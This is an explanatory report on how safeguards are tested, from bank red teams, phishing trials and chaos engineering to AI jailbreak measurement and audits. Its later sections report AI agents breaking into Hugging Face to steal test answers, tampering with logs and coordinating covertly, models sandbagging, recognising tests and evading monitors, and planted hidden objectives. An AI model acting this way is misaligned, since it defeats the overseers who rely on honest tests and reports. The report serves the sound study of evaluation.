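Several parties help choose the threat. The firm selects the functions to test, such as payments or trading, and the authority must approve them. An outside company then researches who might attack the firm and how, and proposes scenarios. The head of the firm's control team, a small group of staff who manage the test, picks at least three of them. The authority's test managers and the testers advise, and the authority approves the final threat report. At most one scenario may involve a threat that nobody has seen yet.

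This arrangement makes it harder for a bank to choose easy tests, as airports' local testers sometimes did, but it doesn't remove the incentive to do so. The bank still selects the researchers and the testers, who presumably hope to be hired again. It may even use its own employees as testers, though it must bring in outsiders for every third test.

Only the authority, the researchers, the testers, the control team and the firm's top management are supposed to know about the test. They use a code name for it where possible. The defenders find out after the attack has ended.

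| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The firm forms its control team and agrees the scope | Up to 6 months after the authority's notice |
| Research | The outside company studies likely attackers | Typically about 4 weeks |
| Attack | Testers work on live systems and report progress every week | At least 12 weeks |
| Replay | Testers and defenders go through the attack together | Within 10 weeks of its end |
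| Repair plan | The firm explains how it will deal with each finding | Within 8 weeks of the authority's notice that the test reports are complete |

A test can easily take a year from the first notice to the replay. The attack alone lasts much longer than most penetration tests because real intruders may spend weeks learning their way around a network, and testers who have to hurry are easier to spot.

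Testers who get stuck may receive a "leg-up", such as a password or access to an internal network, so that they can test the inner defences even when the outer ones hold. If the outer defences stop nine attacks in ten, ten attacks without help would test the inner defences only once on average, while ten attacks with help would test them ten times. The results then need careful interpretation, because testers who reached a payment system with help may not have been able to reach it without help.

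If a defender notices the attack, the control team looks for a way to continue in secret. As a last resort, testers and defenders can finish the exercise together.

The repair plan must state the root cause of each weakness, who is responsible for fixing it and the risk of leaving it unfixed. A similar rule could have helped the TSA fix the weaknesses its inspectors reported. The authority also issues an attestation that the test followed the rules, which a bank can receive even if the testers reached every goal.

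The tests are designed for learning and would be a poor way to estimate a failure rate. By the formula behind the rule of three, a bank that stops the attacks in all three of its scenarios could still have a failure probability of up to 63%. Its next test could be as long as three years away.

### What the tests have found

The UK has a similar programme called CBEST. In the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic*, published in January 2026, regulators summarised 13 tests at banks, insurers and other financial firms. The testers most often played highly capable state hackers, organised criminals and malicious insiders, but many of the weaknesses they exploited were basic:

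- systems without the latest security updates
- weak passwords, or passwords kept in spreadsheets and shared folders
- helpdesks that did little or nothing to check who was calling
- networks that let an intruder move easily from one system to another
- monitoring tools that were too poorly adjusted to catch an attack early.

The regulators counted 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per test. They did not say how many failed, so the success rate is unknown. The count also depends on how finely testers divide an attack into steps. The list of weaknesses is more useful, because it suggests that firms could frustrate even skilled attackers by doing ordinary things better.

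The same firms had rated their own ability to gather and use intelligence about attackers, and on average their ratings exceeded their targets in every area. These ratings may be accurate, but they are little evidence of whether a firm could stop an attack, since a firm can understand attackers well and still store passwords in a spreadsheet.

In August 2026, CISA published the results of two red-team tests it had run at the same time. The team used nearly identical methods against a water utility and a government organisation (WaterISAC, *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope*, 2026). Both had asked for the test, according to *CISA Rolls Out Red Team Advisory to Sharpen Cyber Defense Practices* (Bennet, 2026).

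At the government organisation, the testers took over several workstations and then gained full control of the wider network. The security team never realised, even though its tools had produced alerts. At the water utility, staff caught the first intrusion and isolated the affected computers within minutes. The testers then carried on from inside the network, as if an earlier break-in had worked. Staff intercepted part of what they did next, but the testers still gained full control of the network.

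Two news reports disagreed about which organisations had passed. Starks (2026), in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt simulated attacks*, judged them by whether they noticed and blocked the intruders. Paganini (2026), in *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*, judged them by whether the intruders eventually succeeded. Both descriptions are accurate. The first seems fairer to the utility, because the testers had to change their approach after staff shut them out. But a real attacker might also have tried again, or might already have had access.

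The same team used the same methods in both places, which made this an unusually good comparison between two organisations. But it covers only one water utility and one government body, so it can't show which sector has better security. A week after the results came out, Geller (2026) reported in *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* that the agency was ending some of its free services because of concerns about workload.

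### Fake phishing emails

A phishing email tries to trick someone into clicking a link, opening a file or giving away a password. Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails. Anyone who clicks sees a web page explaining the mistake, so the email is both a challenge test and a lesson.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested whether the training helps. They analysed an eight-month trial in 2023 of about 19,500 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. The centre randomly assigned each person to one of five groups and sent everyone one fake phishing email a month. People who clicked saw some form of training in four of the groups and only an error message in the fifth.

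On average, people in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than those in the comparison group. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as which emails people received, the odds of clicking were 9.5% lower with training. This benefit is unlikely to be due to chance, but it was tiny compared with the differences in click rates between emails. The table shows six of the ten emails.

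| Subject of the email | Clicked, no training | Clicked, four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Email password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Holiday policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

An employer that sent the holiday email in January and the password email in December would see clicks fall from 31% to under 2% even if its training had no effect, and it might well credit the training. To avoid this mistake, it would need to send the same emails to similar people who receive no training, which employers rarely do.

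One reason for the small benefit is that few people had much training. Only those who clicked saw the training page, and fewer than 10% clicked in the first month. More than half of the visits to the page lasted under ten seconds, and people finished the lesson in only 24% of cases. The trial therefore measured the value of running such a programme, which is what an employer needs to know when deciding whether to buy one. It did not measure the value of reading the lesson carefully.

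In the interactive groups, people who had finished a lesson had 19% lower odds of later clicking than those who had not. This is weaker evidence than the main result because finishing was not randomly assigned, and those who finished may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues found no such advantage among people who finished a plain web page, which somewhat supports the idea that the interactive lessons taught something.

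The medical centre also requires yearly security training. Ho and colleagues found no clear relationship between how recently people had completed it and how often they clicked. They had no group without the yearly course, so they could not measure its full effect. But if the course helped and people gradually forgot it, those who had taken it recently should have clicked less often.

In an earlier trial, reported in *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. The results were even less encouraging, as the lessons shown after a click did not make people more resistant and could make them more susceptible.

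Fake emails are still useful for measuring how often a particular group clicks on a particular message, whether one kind of training works better than another, and how quickly staff report something suspicious. Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports allowed fast detection of new phishing campaigns without creating too much work for the security team. Reporting speed may matter more than the click rate, since one quick report can protect everyone who hasn't yet opened the email.

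A click rate does not measure the chance that an attack succeeds. The medical centre set its email filters to let the fake messages through, so the trial tested people without one of the safeguards that normally protect them. Ho and colleagues counted only clicks, and a click may do no harm if the person then refuses to enter a password, or if the password is useless without a second check.

A low click rate can also be falsely reassuring, because an attacker may need just one. Suppose that an attacker emails 20 people who each have an independent 10% chance of clicking. The chance that at least one of them clicks is

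1 − 0.9^20 = 0.88,

or 88%. Lowering each person's chance by 1.7 percentage points reduces this only to 82%. In the trial, 56% of employees clicked at least once in eight months. Ho and colleagues suggest that employers may get more for their money from technical safeguards, such as physical security keys, or password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. These still work when somebody clicks.

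### Breaking things on purpose at Netflix

In 2008 a damaged database stopped Netflix from shipping DVDs for three days. The company moved its systems to computers rented from Amazon, where any one machine could fail without warning. Its engineers wanted the service to keep running when that happened, so they wrote Chaos Monkey, a program that switches off randomly chosen servers. It runs during working hours, when people are available to fix any problems.

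A backup that nobody has used may have hidden failures, like a lifeboat hook that has seized. Chaos Monkey exposes these failures while they are still easy to fix by frequently shutting down servers, so that the backups have to work. It also changes how engineers work, because knowing that a server may be shut down gives them a strong reason to make sure that their programs keep running without it.

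Netflix and other companies developed this into chaos engineering, which treats each deliberate failure as a controlled experiment. The engineers begin with a hypothesis about what users will experience. For example, they might predict that if the film recommendation service fails, people will still start videos at the normal rate because the app will show a standard list instead. Netflix uses the number of videos started per second to measure whether the whole system is working properly.

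They then create the fault for a small share of users and choose a comparison group of the same size whose service works normally. Viewing varies with the time of day, the weather and what else is on, so a drop during the experiment could be unrelated to the fault. Comparing the two groups over the same minutes removes most of this uncertainty.

The groups can be fairly small. Suppose each has 10,000 users, and 1% normally have trouble starting a video. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.3 percentage points between the groups. If the fault raised the share to 1.5% in one group, the engineers would probably detect it, and about 50 more users than usual would have trouble starting a video.

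The fault could be far worse than expected, so the engineers also decide in advance when to stop. Software monitors both groups and ends the experiment if too many people in the faulty group lose service. If it checks often, it will sometimes stop the experiment because of a random fluctuation, but this does little harm, as the engineers can run it again.

Limiting a fault to a few users can hide the most dangerous failures, because a backup that can easily handle 1% of users may collapse when everybody switches to it at once. Netflix therefore also practises moving all its traffic away from a region of Amazon's data centres. When part of one region failed in September 2015, Netflix had only a brief disruption, and its engineers credited these exercises. They are probably right, though nobody can know how Netflix would have done without the exercises.

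Engineers also have to think of a fault before they can inject it. Switching off one server at a time won't reveal an error that every copy of a program shares, such as the leap-year fault described earlier. For some services, injecting faults is too risky. A test that interrupts 50 Netflix viewers does less harm than one that loses 50 bank payments. The European rules for staged attacks forbid testers from deliberately interrupting a firm's critical functions, which is almost exactly what chaos engineers set out to do.

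### Planting defects to test a checker

Software engineers rely heavily on programs that check other programs, and a planted defect serves as a positive control for such a checker.

In mutation testing, a common way to plant faults, engineers make small changes to a working program, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". They then run their usual checks on each altered copy. If the checks miss a change, either the change makes no difference to what the program does or the checks have a gap.

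Planted defects can also help estimate how many real ones remain. If reviewers find 15 of 20 planted defects, they have caught 75%. If they found 30 real defects during the same review, a reasonable estimate of the original number is

30 ÷ 0.75 = 40,

which leaves about 10 undiscovered. The estimate depends on real defects being as easy to find as planted ones, and there is evidence on whether artificial faults resemble real ones. If the real ones are harder to find, more than 10 remain.

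In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) used planted defects to test a system in which AI agents write programs that check mathematical proofs about software. Some defects targeted the proof checkers, and others targeted the ordinary tools that make sure the agents follow the rules.

| Planted defect | Number planted | Passed before repair | Passed after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty test, which can't fail | 7 | 7 | 0 |
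| Misreported result | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Hidden way around a proof | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Change to a protected specification | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| False proof | 5 | 0 | No repair needed |
| Faulty translation | 39 | 0 | No repair needed |

All seven empty tests passed at first, and none passed after the repair. An empty test is an especially awkward defect because it reports success every time, just as a thorough test of sound software would. Nobody would have learned from the results that the system accepted empty tests if some had not been planted.

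The weaknesses the test found were all in the first four rows, where the system accepted 14 of the 17 defects. It accepted none of the 44 defects in the last two rows. A combined pass rate of 23% would hide this difference.

The zeros after repair don't show whether the system would catch a new variant because, as Philipp points out, the second round used the same defects that the repairs were written to stop. After a first attempt to fix the misreported results, an outside reviewer came up with two new variants, and both passed. The total of three in the table includes these two.

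A stronger test would hide some defects from the people making the repairs. The person planting the defects could create 14 empty tests of different kinds, reveal seven, and save the other seven until the repairs were finished. If the repaired system caught all seven hidden defects, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 35%. That limit is still high, but the result would be evidence about defects that nobody had designed the repairs around.

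### Real attackers have fewer rules

Testers have to obey the law and stay within the agreed scope. The European rules forbid them to destroy equipment without permission, attack systems outside the scope or reveal what they find. These rules are sensible because the tests run on live systems that hold people's money. But a real attacker can go after a supplier, an employee's home computer or a phone company. The Lapsus$ hackers, whom the Cyber Safety Review Board investigated, took over people's phone numbers to get past login checks. A red team hired by a bank has no right to try this on a phone company's customers.

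Regulators can widen the scope to some extent. When several European firms that share a technology supplier hold a joint test, at least one scenario must include the supplier's systems. The Bank of England reports that UK testers also often simulate an attack that begins at a supplier. Such a simulation can show what an intruder would do after getting in through the supplier, but not how hard the supplier would be to break into.

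Testers also run out of time. In CISA's 2022 test, the team failed to reach two sensitive systems. A second login check stopped it at one, and the test ended before it could finish carrying out a workable plan to reach the other. Simple scoring would count both as successes for the defenders, but only the first shows that a safeguard worked, since an attacker with more time would presumably have reached the second system.

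The result of a simulated attack depends heavily on how skilled the testers are. Suppose a network has five usable routes in, and a tester has an independent 30% chance of finding each one. The chance of finding none is 0.7^5, or about 17%. For a better tester with a 60% chance of finding each, it is about 1%. A clean report from the first tester is therefore much weaker evidence that the network is secure, though the two reports may look the same.

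The European rules require an outside team to have a manager with at least five years in the field and two other testers with at least two years each, and the testers must supply at least five references. Experience is a reasonable guide to skill, but it doesn't show how many weaknesses a team would miss. Regulators could measure that more directly by giving each team a practice network with known weaknesses.

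Finally, tests rely on techniques that somebody already knows, most obviously in automated simulations. A company can raise its score by writing one alarm for each technique in the catalogue, much as screeners learn to recognise familiar fakes. An attacker who does something slightly different may then set off none of the alarms. CISA (2024) found a similar problem when it tested a federal agency. The agency's defenders looked for signs of known attacks, which made it harder for them to notice other methods.

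Human testers can improvise, but their scenarios also come largely from past attacks, so good tests depend on good investigations of real incidents. In 2023, for example, hackers used a stolen digital key against Microsoft. Testers can give themselves a similar key and see what happens next, but they can't reproduce the theft because nobody has explained how it happened.

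## Testing the safeguards of AI systems

A criminal might ask an AI model for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer. Models can also cause harm that nobody asked for, especially when they work as agents, which run programs and use the internet with little supervision. Developers use different safeguards for these two threats.

Developers guard against misuse by training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what users send and what the model answers, and watching for suspicious accounts. They guard against the model's own misbehaviour mainly by trying to train it to stay within its instructions. They also audit it for hidden flaws and run automatic monitors that read its reasoning and actions and can stop it.

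### How long it takes to break a safeguard

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests the misuse safeguards of leading models. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends that developers:

- state what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they have in mind
- list the safeguards, including any that keep attackers from using the model at all
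- collect evidence from red teams, fixed sets of harmful requests and automated attacks, with outsiders running or checking some of the tests
- plan regular retests, because people keep finding new attacks
- decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough.

Without a stated requirement, people can disagree about whether a safeguard has failed. In June 2026 a hacker claimed to have bypassed the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model that the AI company Anthropic had just released. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company replied that this wasn't a real jailbreak (a technique that defeats a model's safeguards). Anthropic later published a list of the harms that the model's filters are and are not meant to stop, and a draft scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

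A universal jailbreak works on a range of harmful requests. By December 2025, AISI had found one in every system it had tested, so all of them would have failed a simple pass-or-fail test, and measuring the effort required was more informative. Experts needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. The UK government described this as a rise from minutes to several hours.

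The improvement is real but does not extend equally to all threats. A speaker in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* described a model that took about 5 hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Developers had presumably worked hardest on the threat that worried them most. Expert hours can also become outdated as a measure of how well a safeguard holds up. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks even in the best defended systems, and a program's time costs much less than an expert's.

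The testers also had help that most attackers lack. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave AISI's team unreleased versions of its safeguards, the reasoning of its monitors, and models with some guardrails removed. It also switched off some layers so that the team could test others. This help makes a short test more productive, as do the passwords that banks give their red teams, but it means that we can't directly infer how long an outsider would need from the hours the team spent.

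To judge the risk, a developer also has to know how many attackers would give up. *An example safety case for safeguards against misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes a hypothetical developer that takes its red team's estimate of the effort needed to get past the safeguards and puts it into a model of how much the AI would help people cause harm. If 1,000 people a year tried to misuse an AI, and 30% would persist for ten minutes but only 2% for five hours, a safeguard that took five hours to get past instead of ten minutes would cut the number who got through from 300 to 20. The red team can estimate how long an attack takes, but these percentages are invented, and real ones would be very hard to get.

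Outsiders can do such tests before release only if the developer lets them. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the two had previously worked together.

### When success rates are comparable

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful answer. People use these rates to rank models or attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many of these rankings are unjustified. They say a comparison is meaningful only if the rates estimate comparable quantities and do so accurately.

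They found a study that broke the first condition. It reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival, but it gave its own attack 392 tries at each request and the rival only one. An attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent try would succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. The new attack may have been better, but comparing these two success rates can't establish that.

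Developers can face the same problem in reverse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, describes a test that the model passes only if it withstands every attack in a series. A model that withstands 99% of single attacks would withstand all of 100 independent attacks only 37% of the time, so a headline could give its success rate as either 99% or 37%.

The second condition fails when the requests aren't really harmful. One study's 160 "harmful" requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Ten others were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the rules in only one case. They considered seven borderline and two plainly acceptable. The study had reported success rates of over 80% in this category for two OpenAI models and presented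 them as a failure of the company's safeguards.

Errors in scoring can also make equally safe models look different. Testers usually have a program, called a judge, decide which answers are harmful. If a model really gives harmful answers to a share α of the requests, the expected score is

measured rate = α × (share of harmful answers caught) + (1 − α) × (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged).

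A judge can measure different rates of harmful answers for two models that both give them half the time. It might catch 76% of the first model's harmful answers and wrongly flag 16% of its harmless ones, giving a measured rate of 46%. For the second model, it might catch 90% and wrongly flag 30%, giving 60%. The judge is right 80% of the time in both cases, so its overall accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report the judge's errors separately for each model and each kind of attack. They cite a real case in which judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models.

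The choice of attacks can favour a newer model too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the system card, OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreak tests used attacks designed to beat its earlier models, so lower scores were expected for those models. However, half of the attacks came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in training, which makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognise the attacks.

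The research nonprofit FAR.AI published a fairer comparison between companies in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It ran the same attacks on four models and estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemistry. Finding one cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

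These prices assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, an expert found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also used a selection of known attacks, and other attacks could change the ranking. But an attacker who can choose among the four models will care most about the cheapest, provided it is capable enough to help.

### Eight test suites

A developer can also send a model a fixed list of harmful requests and count the harmful answers. Kaur audited eight such lists, each with between 250 and 2,100 requests. The table shows the chance that a model gives no harmful answers during a test, for different true rates of harmful answers. It assumes that the requests are independent.

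| True rate of harmful answers | 250 requests | 520 requests | 2,100 requests | 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

Seven of the eight suites are large enough to test for harmful answers at a rate of about 1 in 100, because they have the 299 items needed to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%. None is large enough for a rate of 1 in 1,000, and at 1 in 100,000 a model would pass even the largest suite almost every time. If people send a model a million requests for help with weapons, a rate of 1 in 100,000 means ten harmful answers.

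Automation makes larger tests practical. Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models with 7,826 different harmful requests. By Kaur's calculation, that many independent requests with no failures would be enough for harms with rates near 1 in 1,000, which require 2,995 requests, but not for those near 1 in 10,000, which require 29,956. For the rarest harms, Kaur recommends looking for other evidence instead of asking for bigger test suites.

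Comparing two models' rates takes more requests than putting an upper limit on one model's rate. When the true rates are 1% and 0.5%, a suite of 250 requests has a 15% chance of detecting the difference, and a suite of 2,100 has a 59% chance. An 80% chance requires about 3,700 requests per model. A company that reports no significant difference between its old and new models may have run a test too small to detect one.

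Kaur's audit treats the suites as more alike than they are. One measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, and another is a multiple-choice quiz about safety. The audit also assumes its harm rates, so it shows what each suite could prove at a given rate, not how dangerous any model is.

Kaur also compared two of the suites with 9,089 messages from real chatbot users and found them very different. This is to be expected, because most people aren't trying to make weapons. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

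Companies often leave out the numbers readers need for such calculations. In nine public safety documents, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful cases and tests. In that result, Claude 2 gave a harmful answer in four of 328 cases. But testers had collected five answers to each request, and the document doesn't give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640 collected.

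### What red teams leave out

A red team usually stops once the model has produced something harmful. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object that this doesn't show whether anyone could use the answer, or whether they could have managed with a search engine. They recommend having volunteers attempt a safe stand-in task with and without the model, then dividing the success rate with the model by the rate without it. If 30% of people succeed with ordinary tools and 45% succeed with the model's help, the ratio is 1.5. If people succeed only with the model, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as the most serious warning.

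This would measure something closer to actual harm, but it is much slower than sending prompts to a model, and its value depends on the task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether results on one safe task predict results on others before using them to predict results on a dangerous one. Even if they do, the final prediction still requires extrapolating from safe tasks to a dangerous one.

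Tests of the model itself also leave out some of the safeguards around it. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that evaluators mostly ignore access controls and account monitoring. It adds that a company may sell the same model with different safeguards to different customers, so a result for one set of safeguards doesn't cover the others. It also recommends that developers report false alarms on harmless requests. Filters that are too sensitive can stop scientists and security engineers from doing legitimate work.

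Developers use red teams' findings to train the model to refuse the attacks that succeeded, then test it again. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) argue that even many rounds of this can't guarantee safety, because a general-purpose model can receive far more kinds of request than anyone can try. Most safeguards in this report can't guarantee safety either, but the repairs still help because removing easy attacks forces people to put more effort into finding new ones.

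### Planting a flaw for auditors to find

Audits for hidden flaws need positive controls too. Researchers can train a model to have a particular flaw and see whether auditors who don't know about it can find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have the kind of hidden objective that an audit is meant to find. Developers often train models using a reward model, a program that scores answers. The researchers taught their model that reward models have odd biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, and trained it to exploit some of these biases. The model then also exploited others that it had only read about. It had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

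Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, and three found it. The successful teams could study the model's internal workings and its training data. The team that failed could only send the model messages and read its answers, which is all most outside testers can do.

The experiment shows that an audit can succeed, but it doesn't establish how often audits will. Even if the four teams had been equivalent, three successes in four would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The teams also presumably expected to find a flaw. Airport screeners and radiologists miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and auditors who have passed twenty sound models in a row may do the same. To measure false alarms, researchers would have to include some models without a planted flaw.

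A planted flaw may also differ from a natural one. The researchers had put documents about the odd preferences into the training data, where a team could find them. A flaw that developed by accident might leave no such documents, or might affect the model's behaviour less consistently. It could also be easier to find if it were cruder than a flaw researchers had worked to hide. Testing with many flaws planted in different ways would help, but nobody can be sure that they cover the natural ones.

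In December 2025, AISI published the results of a similar exercise comparing ten methods of detecting "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Such a model is particularly hard to audit because it is working against the auditor.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested, much as Volkswagen's cars polluted less during emissions tests. It could do this without a long-term plan if it had learned in training that good behaviour is rewarded in situations that look like tests.

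A flawed model that has a 90% chance of recognising the test environment, and behaves perfectly whenever it does, has at least a 90% chance of a clean result, whether testers send it a hundred requests or a million. A sound model would pass nearly every time, so by the likelihood ratio explained earlier, a clean result lowers the odds that the model is flawed by only about a tenth. Kaur makes the same point about combining several kinds of test, which don't count as independent evidence if the model makes one decision about how to behave in all of them. Positive controls don't solve the problem unless the controls also behave better in tests.

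This problem has arisen in practice with GPT-6 Astra. Transformer reported that references to being tested appeared much more often in Astra's written reasoning than in GPT-5.6 Sol's. The true rate of test awareness may be higher still, since Astra puts less of its reasoning into words. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, concluded that this limited what its tests of the model could show.

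Reading a model's reasoning has been one of the main ways to notice such behaviour, but this is becoming harder. In its system card, OpenAI reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. Astra could also do badly on a test without being noticed when told to, and could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI stressed that these results came mostly from tests where it had told the model to evade monitoring.

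### What testers learned in 2026

The Decoder reported that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal solutions to ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test they were taking. The evaluation organisation METR and the safety group Redwood Research investigated. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

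About 1,200 agents communicated without authorization, although each was in an environment meant to be separate. beSpacific (2026), which reposted the opening of the report, describes a shared message board where agents coordinated the hack. Testing one agent at a time could not have revealed this cooperation. The investigation was limited, with three people working at OpenAI for a total of six days.

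The incident also showed that testing an AI system can be dangerous. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, part of the problem was where the company had applied its safeguards. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to strengthen the isolation and monitoring of its systems. During a routine AISI cybersecurity test, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had also found cheating in all of its tests of models' hacking abilities, which makes a high score harder to interpret.

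OpenAI then turned the Hugging Face incident into a new challenge test. It gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks, along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol took one of these opportunities in 56% of tests. Behavior this frequent isn't hard to measure, but somebody first had to think of looking for it, as did the investigators of the Dali's loose wire.

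GPT-6 Astra never misbehaved when the test gave it the chance. This is encouraging, but a model could also produce this result by recognising the test. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. Later that month, AISI published simulations in which Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Both results can be right because the two tests gave the model different opportunities to misbehave, but the first result alone would have given too favourable a view of the model.

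The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of incidents besides the Hugging Face break-in, across all the major AI companies. METR wants the companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, to find out what drove the misbehaviour and how it arose from the models' training and the conditions they were used in. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out these investigations or at least review them.

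## Whether test results predict what happens in real incidents

Researchers can check a test by giving it to many safeguards and comparing their scores with how they perform in real incidents. If safeguards with high scores do no better than those with low scores, the test is measuring the wrong thing. The comparison requires safeguards with different scores, many incidents and a record of those incidents. Cars meet these conditions because dozens of models undergo the same crash test and US authorities record every fatal crash on public roads.

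### Crash ratings and driver deaths

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation, crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. In the side test it introduced in 2003, a 1,500 kg barrier shaped like the front of an SUV or pickup hits the driver's side at 50 km/h. Dummies the size of a small woman sit in the driver's seat and the seat behind it. IIHS rates the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor, based on the dummies' injury readings, how well the car protects their heads and how far its side caves in.

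Teoh and Lund (2011), in *IIHS side crash test ratings and occupant death risk in real-world crashes*, compared these ratings with US driver deaths from 2000 to 2009. They sorted cars into 72 groups, each covering the versions of one model that shared a rating. For each rating, they divided the number of drivers killed in left-side crashes by the estimated number involved in them. They left the rear dummy's readings out of the ratings because those readings have little to do with the driver's risk.

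| Driver rating | Drivers killed | Deaths per 100,000 drivers in left-side crashes | Adjusted risk compared with "poor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 150 | 92 | 70% lower |
| Acceptable | 44 | 136 | 64% lower |
| Marginal | 99 | 190 | 49% lower |
| Poor | 64 | 347 | – |

The last column allows for the driver's age and sex and the car's weight and type. These adjustments matter because cars with good ratings may also be heavier or have safer drivers. Suppose that the rating makes no difference, but that there are 50 deaths per 100,000 crashes in heavy cars and 150 in light ones. If 80% of good-rated cars are heavy, and only 20% of poor-rated ones are, the death rates are

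good: 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 150 = 70

poor: 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 150 = 130.

The good-rated cars look 46% safer, although a comparison of cars of the same weight would show no difference.

In the real-world data, an extra 500 pounds of vehicle weight was associated with about 18% lower odds of death, and drivers aged 65 or over were about twice as likely to die as those aged 30 to 64. The adjustments changed the main result only slightly. Without them, the odds of death were 76% lower in good-rated cars than in poor-rated ones.

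Teoh and Lund could not adjust for the possibility that people who take more risks may have chosen poor-rated cars and had more violent crashes. The side ratings also predicted deaths in crashes that the test doesn't imitate. Per registered car, people in good-rated cars were 68% less likely than people in poor-rated cars to die in a crash that hit their side of the car, but they were also 57% less likely to die in a frontal crash and 65% less likely to die in a rear one.

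Teoh and Lund attribute the difference in frontal deaths to cabin strength, since a cabin strong enough to resist a blow from the side also holds up better in other crashes. This is plausible, because the rating for the car's structure predicted driver deaths better than any other part of the test. But good-rated cars may also have been more likely to have electronic stability control, which helps prevent crashes. If factors like this explained the whole difference in frontal deaths, better side protection would account for a reduction of only about 26%. The 70% figure may be too high, but the real benefit is probably much larger than 26%, because comparing deaths per crash, which removes most differences in how often cars crash, gave almost the same result as comparing deaths per registered car.

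The study also leaves out one of the test's main benefits. No car had earned a good rating without head-protecting airbags, but the study included only cars with side airbags for the head and torso as standard. The 70% is therefore the advantage of a good rating over a poor one among cars that all had these airbags.

### Later crash studies

Both authors worked for IIHS, which has an interest in showing that its tests save lives, and its staff also did much of the later research. *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests* (Teoh and Arbelaez, 2022) extended the data to 2016 and used the test's measurements instead of its ratings. According to Mueller, an IIHS engineer, an earlier version of this analysis found that cars with lower measurements had lower death rates. An improvement can therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't raise a car's rating.

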